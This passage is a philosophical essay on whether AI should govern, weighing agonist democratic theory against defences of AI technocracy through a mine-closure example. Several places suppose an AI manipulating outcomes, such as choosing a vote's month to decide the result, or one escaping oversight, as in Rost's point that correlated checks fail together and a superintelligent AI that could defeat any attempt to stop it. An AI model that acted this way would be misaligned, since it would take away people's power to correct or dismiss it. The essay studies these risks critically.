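An AI that only advises would leave power with elected people, so Lefort would have few objections as long as other experts could dispute its findings. Mouffe would look at how officials use the advice. If the AI recommends closing the mine and the minister announces that it has found the best policy, the advice has depoliticized the decision as thoroughly as an order would. She could accept an AI that reported that closure scores higher if jobs are weighted below about 0.53 and that keeping the mine open scores higher if they are weighted above that. The council would then have to choose a weight and defend it.

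Rancière would still object if that report limited the council to two options, because he called this kind of narrowing consensus. The herders' claim that the land cannot be traded for jobs has no place on a scale from 0 to 1. He could accept the adviser as a source of information if the council also had to deal with claims outside the adviser's model.

Formal authority may also matter less than habit. If councillors have to give written reasons for departing from the AI's advice but not for following it, departing from it is riskier. After a few years the council might follow the advice nearly every time, and the AI would in effect be making the decisions. Requiring written reasons in both cases would remove that particular pressure.

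### Democracy written as constraints

All but the first of the five designs put democratic procedures around an AI. Staunæs argues in *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* that democracy can be written as a set of constraints that any governing algorithm has to satisfy. The constraints come from a resolution adopted at a 2025 exhibition in Aarhus that was billed as a world congress of AI-led politicians. Their strict ranking comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, under which a robot may obey a command only if doing so harms no human.

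In this scheme a governing algorithm *D* takes in signals, such as votes, protests and measurements, together with the state of the world, and produces laws, budgets and other operations. It receives three scores:

1. Habitability, *H*(*D*), measures how well it preserves the systems people depend on, from the climate to schools and archives. *D* counts as democratic only if *H*(*D*) stays above a fixed floor for decades.
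2. Contestability, *C*(*D*), measures how far the people it governs can interrupt and change what it does. Among the algorithms above the floor, the one with the highest *C* is the most democratic.
3. Extension, *E*(*D*), measures how far it gives standing to those it already affects but does not recognize. It only breaks ties in *C*.

Suppose the floor is 50 and the region has three candidates:

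| Government | *H* | *C* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council that lets the mine poison the river | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| An AI whose weights residents can easily change | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| An AI that recognizes the herders but is slightly harder to change | 90 | 65 | 80 |

The council is disqualified, and the first AI beats the second by 70 to 65, although the second has a much higher total. Staunæs rejects totals because whoever chose the weights would become a "hidden sovereign". This is close to the agonists' complaint about the objective function. An AI that did exactly what its designers intended, in full public view, would still score zero on contestability if the people it governed could not change it. Staunæs also ranks contestability above extension because recognizing people is worth little if it doesn't change how the system treats them, and Rancière would have agreed with at least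 that point.

But the ranking depends on numbers that somebody has to supply. If the floor were 60, the AI that recognizes the herders would win. If the contestability scores were uncertain by five points, the order of the two AI systems could flip. Staunæs acknowledges this problem and proposes to handle it with margins and rules for ties. Staunæs also accepts that people will keep disputing the scores and the floor, and wants every change to them made public.

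If residents can vote to lower the floor, it does not bind them, but if they cannot, they have lost control of perhaps the most important number in the scheme. An AI could then cite habitability as a reason to overrule them, much as Schmitt's sovereign cites an emergency. Written constitutions have the same problem with clauses that nobody may amend. A specification can name a court or an assembly to settle such disputes, but it cannot make the losers accept the ruling. For Mouffe, that acceptance comes more from shared practices and loyalties than from rules.

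The specification also cannot include people whose claim nobody has yet recognized. Staunæs gives standing to everyone the system's infrastructure already acts on, and adds that deleting their records does not remove them from that group. This improves on the mine's original dataset, because a herder could argue that the mine affects him even if he appears in no file. But *E* changes only after somebody hears that argument and agrees with it. In Rancière's account, the uncounted part exists only while people are making such a claim, so no programmer could enter it as a variable beforehand.

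Staunæs tried out the constraints in a 2026 art installation in Linz, where AI agents acted out clashes between these constraints. In one storyline, the governing algorithm shuts down and a new version takes over. The installation shows that the constraints can generate political stories, but nobody lived under the governments in those stories.

### Contest on the system's timetable

An AI government that followed any of these designs might itself organize the votes, hearings and appeals. A timetable is acceptable in itself, since elections have one too and Lefort thought democratic competition needed permanent rules, but it is dangerous to let the ruler control it. Suppose 53 per cent of people support closing the mine in January, when the air is worst, and 47 per cent in July. An AI allowed to choose the month of the annual vote could then determine the result without tampering with any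 ballots.

A law that fixed the month would solve that problem, but the AI could still write the question or decide who may speak. Crawford mentions the political theorist James Tully's view of politics as a game whose players can change the rules while they play. That view suggests judging a scheduled contest by whether the challengers can change the date, the question and the list of participants, even when the AI forecasts that it will lose. A contest that passed this test could satisfy Lefort and Mouffe. Rancière would add that the herders who walked into the council chamber were not on anyone's list, and that what mattered was whether the councillors listened.

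Breaking the rules of a contest does not make it democratic. In 2009 members of the online forum 4chan hijacked Time magazine's poll on the world's most influential people. Their software voted for the forum's founder and arranged the other leading names so that the first letters spelled a joke. Crawford counts trolls and hackers among the key players in an agonistic system. Mouffe has good reason to be stricter, because an adversary in her sense accepts other people's right to take part, and the hackers made everyone else's votes worthless.

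An AI could also act as the opposition. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) uses AI agents to confront inexperienced designers with conflicts, and warns that merely inviting tension into a design process can become tokenism. A government's AI could similarly play an asthma sufferer and argue with a miner for an hour. The miner might understand the case for closure better afterwards, but the AI could not defeat him at the next election and would not have to breathe the dust if he won.

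## Where the case against AI rule reaches too far

Lefort, Rancière and Mouffe give reasons to think that conflict over ends is part of what democracy is. To conclude that AI rule would be wrong, a critic also has to show that governing mainly involves disputed ends, that an AI would handle them worse than human rulers do, that it could not leave them open to dispute, and that the loss of democracy would outweigh whatever the AI achieved. Each of these claims faces serious objections.

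### Tasks with shared ends

Some goals of government, such as clean drinking water, are not in dispute. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) uses traffic as an example. An AI that controlled lights and speed limits could let people drive faster when the danger was low and stop making them wait at empty crossings. If most of what governments do is like this, the critics' argument applies only to the rest.

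But Sætra's traffic system has two goals, to keep traffic moving and to minimize casualties. Suppose a higher speed limit saves 1,000 drivers two minutes each a day and causes one extra serious injury a year. Somebody has to weigh the roughly 12,000 hours of driving saved each year against that injury. People seldom argue about this trade-off, perhaps because nobody has described it to them that way.

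It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks will stay uncontroversial. In 2017 Boston's school district used an algorithm from MIT to decide when each school should start. The algorithm completed in about thirty minutes computations that typically took weeks, and its timetable changed 84 per cent of start times, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). More high schools would start later, so that teenagers could sleep more, and more elementary schools would finish earlier. Parents protested that they would have to pay for more after-school care, and the district dropped the plan in December, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

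Probably few of the parents objected to teenagers getting more sleep. They disagreed about how much it mattered compared with a family's working day, and some disagreed with how the district made its decision. According to the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS Start Time Process Showed Little Respect for Parents, Students*, parents and students working with an education-justice alliance wanted the district to start from "a different value", respect for students and families.

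Boston shows that a technical task can become political, but not that every task already is. A sensible rule would let an AI run a task until people objected, and then let them take it back. That rule would permit a great deal of automation, but it would not let an AI or an official have the final say over which tasks are settled. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that AI should not govern.

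### Worse than what?

If every government is police in Rancière's sense, or hegemony in Mouffe's, then government by parliament is too, and a critic has to explain why government by AI would be worse.

Rancière and Mouffe rank some orders above others, but their standards do not always favour human officials. A herder whose permit depends on a clerk with friends at the mining company might prefer a machine. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher quotes the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's claim that automation "protects minorities and other weaker groups" by limiting human discretion. Zarsky also suspected that privileged people dislike automated profiling because they cannot rely on it to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce them.

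Rost (2026) makes a better comparative argument in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Legislators oversee a central bank by reading its minutes, questioning its governors and replacing them. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer questions. Rost argues that if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on how well the overseers can judge the AI's work.

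Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse 30 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, as with the bank, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time. If they all fail whenever the overseers cannot follow the work, as with the AI, all three miss it 30 per cent of the time. Each check would catch the AI as often as the bank, but the AI would be about eleven times as likely to escape all three. This argument holds even if every government involves power and exclusion. It applies only to an AI that is far more capable than its overseers, so it would not count against a program that sorts grazing permits.

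### An AI that is unsure what people want

Critics usually target an AI that maximizes one fixed formula, but an AI need not work that way. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on AI, has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers whether such an AI might act as an executive rather than a legislature.

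Suppose the AI that has to decide about the mine thinks the residents' weight on jobs is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7:

| Weight on jobs | Keep the mine | Close the mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 50.5 |
| Average | 57.5 | 55.75 |

An AI that is uncertain how to rank ends can still act on one ranking. If it has to act at once, it keeps the mine open, exactly as an AI certain of a weight of 0.55 would. Somebody also had to choose its starting probabilities.

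If the AI can ask the residents for the weight before it acts, it will score 61 or 65, an average of 63. That is 5.5 points more than its expected score from acting at once, so it will ask them if the delay lowers its score by less than 5.5 points. This is an advantage over an AI with a fixed formula, which has no reason to consult anyone about ends.

Unfortunately, the advantage of asking shrinks as the AI learns about the residents, so it will consult them less often. When it is 95 per cent sure that the weight is 0.7, asking raises its expected score only from 64.25 to 64.8, and even a short delay might lower the score by more than that. Citizens, by contrast, keep their vote even when pollsters can predict it perfectly.

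An AI could instead decline to weigh jobs against health. Keeping the mine open is better for jobs and closing it is better for health, so the AI would report both options and stop. Somebody would then have to choose, or the mine would stay open by default. An AI that deferred to people whenever they disagreed would be an adviser rather than a government, and the critics could mostly accept it in that role.

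So a flexible objective moves the choice of ends up a level, to the starting probabilities, the list of people the AI consults and the penalty it assigns to delay. That alone is not a strong complaint, because constitutions do the same when an assembly writes the rules for amending them. It matters more whether people can change these higher-level choices. If citizens could vote each year on when the AI must consult them, and the AI could not overrule the vote, that would answer much of the critics' charge.

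### What conflict costs

Sætra's defence of AI technocracy has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

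Sætra tests the argument by imagining a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests it easily outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how. He thinks the society should consider using it, and that an AI with the same record would also have a good claim to make policy, if people supervised it and still set society's goals. He assumes the third premise without arguing for it, and says that until AI can do this his paper is "null and void".

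Sætra then answers five objections. The first two are that people need political activity to live well and that no government is legitimate without it. He replies that everyone could still debate society's values, and that this debate would be easier to join than one about the details of policy. In one of his examples, people affected by a food-donation service helped design its algorithm, and the service became more efficient and seemed fairer to them. The third objection is that computers should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing, but he points out that this would rule out brake assist in cars. The last two concern transparency and accountability. He replies that politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that a human council or the system's makers could answer for the system's decisions.

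His weakest assumption is that the box's tests would show it was governing well. They would measure how well it met the goals people gave it, not whether those goals expressed what people cared about. In Boston, the algorithm did well at its goals, but the parents complained about something those goals left out.

Still, the Boston case also supports Sætra, because giving in to the protest meant losing a plan that officials had found would spread the better start times equally across the major racial and ethnic groups. The MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* describes how its writer had backed the protesting parents but came to think the city had abandoned what might have been its first real improvement in school busing for decades. The writer also doubted that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily.

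While people argue about a change, whoever benefits from the existing arrangement goes on benefiting. Those people are often the better off, but not always. A lawsuit that delays a mine's expansion, for example, protects the herders. In Boston, some of the people with the most to lose were not privileged. The education-justice campaigners said the new times would be a severe hardship for some parents. Even if the plan was fairer overall, it could have been terrible for a mother with no one to look after her child in the afternoon.

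Instrumentalists think democracy is justified by its results, so they have no principled reason to prefer a slow and quarrelsome parliament to a better governor. Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that if an AI overcame its biases, security flaws and other dangers and governed better than people, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing it power as a moral obligation.

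Rost gives instrumentalists a reason to hesitate. They need good measures of success to judge the AI's results independently. But if the AI understands far better than they do how those measures relate to what people value, they may be unable to tell whether the measures are any good. This worry is serious for effects spread over decades or over a whole society, but less so for the effects of a mine, because residents can count asthma attacks and lost jobs for themselves.

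### Undemocratic, but wrong?

Even if the critics are right that an AI government could not be a democracy, they must also explain why democracy matters, and why it matters enough to reject government by AI. Many committed democrats accept central banks and constitutional courts, although voters do not control their decisions.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason for preferring democracy to rule by those who know best. Instrumental reasons concern consequences, such as worse inequality. Non-instrumental reasons would hold even if the consequences were good, because being dominated is bad in itself.

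The agonists use both instrumental arguments, which depend on consequences, and non-instrumental ones, without always separating them. Lefort's warning about the party that claims to embody the people is partly about consequences, and one could answer that part by showing that an AI would not persecute anyone. Rancière's claim that nobody has a title to rule is non-instrumental, so good results would not answer it. Mouffe appeals to the liberty and equality that democratic institutions are supposed to uphold. Her appeal gives people who share those values a reason to refuse AI rule, but it does not establish how much prosperity or health they should give up to avoid it.

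Sætra has drawn a similar lesson from his own defence. According to a University of Oslo summary of one of his talks, he thinks democracy may need new and stronger defences if human involvement in politics matters. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said every society mixes technocracy and democracy but "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

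### Too ambiguous for an algorithm

Some objections to AI rule do not depend on claims about the nature of society or the permanence of conflict. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that politics begins where the evidence runs out. He says algorithms need well-defined problems and produce binary answers. They cannot question whether a problem makes sense, and they struggle to tell what is relevant to it. A child can recognize a cat after seeing two pictures, but a machine needs an enormous number. Innerarity does not deny that people could hand politics over to such systems, but he thinks they would get a series of bad decisions on the central issues, however far the technology advanced.

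Much of Innerarity's argument is now outdated. Computers store both music and arguments as zeros and ones, but that doesn't make either of them binary. Language models now routinely interpret vague requests, and the Habermas Machine helped people with conflicting opinions find common ground. An AI might still misjudge what matters in an unfamiliar situation, but ministers do too, and Innerarity's argument doesn't show that the AI's errors must always be worse.

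Innerarity's point that evidence cannot settle every decision is stronger. But where the evidence leaves no correct answer, an AI would be no worse at choosing than a council. To object to an AI making that choice, he needs his separate claim that democratic decisions are ultimately legitimate because the people authorized them, not because they are good. Better algorithms do not weaken that claim, because it does not depend on what algorithms can do.

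### Answering for decisions

Danaher argues that a procedure has legitimate power over people only if they can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. He gives the example of some Amazon warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that very different products sit side by side. The system wastes less and works faster, but the staff cannot find anything without the software. They know what it is for, but Danaher thinks citizens would need to know more than that. If a system selected people for tax audits, he argues, they should be able to examine and criticize the factors it used.

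Danaher does not conclude that people should reject such systems, since catching more tax evaders pays for public services. But he does not accept Sætra's reply that governments are already hard to understand, because he thinks an existing problem does not excuse making it worse.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity is not wrong in itself, but makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms, it argues, do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. That may be true, but the officials who install them do. If a miner lost his job and the minister could not tell him why, the minister would have failed to meet an obligation to him, even if the software had none.

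Greater capability could strengthen or weaken this objection. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to read an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could read all of it and still not follow. Research may solve opacity, but incomprehensibility should get worse as AI improves. A more capable AI might also explain itself better, and people can often check an answer they could never have found themselves. However, someone who cannot follow the reasoning may be unable to tell an accurate explanation from a merely persuasive one.

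People can live with not fully understanding their rulers if they can dismiss them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the worry that people would stop trying to dismiss an AI ruler. It asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone regards as superintelligent. If nobody felt qualified, the AI's authority would be unconditional in practice, even if the law set conditions on it.

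### Equal standing

A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that does not entitle her to control your diet. Rost recounts that Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should be in charge because they know best. The inference fails however much the expert knows, so this objection to AI rule does not depend on any defect in the AI.

Sparrow objects to such a boss because, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he thinks people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices without having to respect their interests, even if that person never interferes. A kind owner's pet, for example, can roam the house only while the owner allows it. Citizens avoid this position when their government has to give them reasons and they can stop it if the reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligent AI could defeat any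 attempt to stop it, so however benevolent it was, people would live as they liked only because it let them.

This objection grows stronger as AI becomes more capable, and it hardly applies to an AI that people can reliably switch off. It may also apply too widely. Most of the time, a country's army could seize power, yet we do not usually call its citizens slaves. Sparrow could answer that soldiers may refuse an order to fire on their neighbours, whereas an AI that ran the army's machines would need no one's cooperation.

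Other philosophers argue that unequal power is wrong because it marks some people as inferior to others. Lechterman doubts that this objection applies to rule by an AI, which would not live among us or collect privileges. But Niko Kolodny, a leading defender of the idea, suggests that inferiority may not require a particular superior. In *Replies*, he discusses an account of power asymmetry that involves no "identifiable superior individual" and reads it as an account of unequal status.

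In any case, a real AI has owners. Sætra accepts that putting an AI in power would in a sense put its makers in power. He thinks no group would have reason to object to rule by a box that no human made, but he makes this claim only for such a box. Even if the herders don't feel inferior to a machine, they could well feel inferior to the company that maintains it. But this does not show that only elections would help. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, thinks people who care about equality should be open to other ways of limiting the hierarchy in political rule.

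Even an AI with no owners might deprive people of something. Lechterman describes the view that citizens would feel alienated from a society they had not made, however well it served them. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to an AI. But the paper also argues that no form of such rule gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. If an AI closed the mine and taxed the region's residents to support the miners, the residents would only have been fortunate, whereas they would have done something admirable together if they had argued for years and then chosen the same outcome themselves.

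None of these objections from standing weakens as AI improves, but acting on them means forgoing greater benefits. It would be easy to decline an AI that would shorten hospital queues by a week, but much harder to decline one that would halve child deaths. Parents whose children died as a result might not think self-government was worth it. Lechterman allows that many people might give up self-government for such benefits, and Sparrow, who regards the prospect as a threat, concedes that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets.
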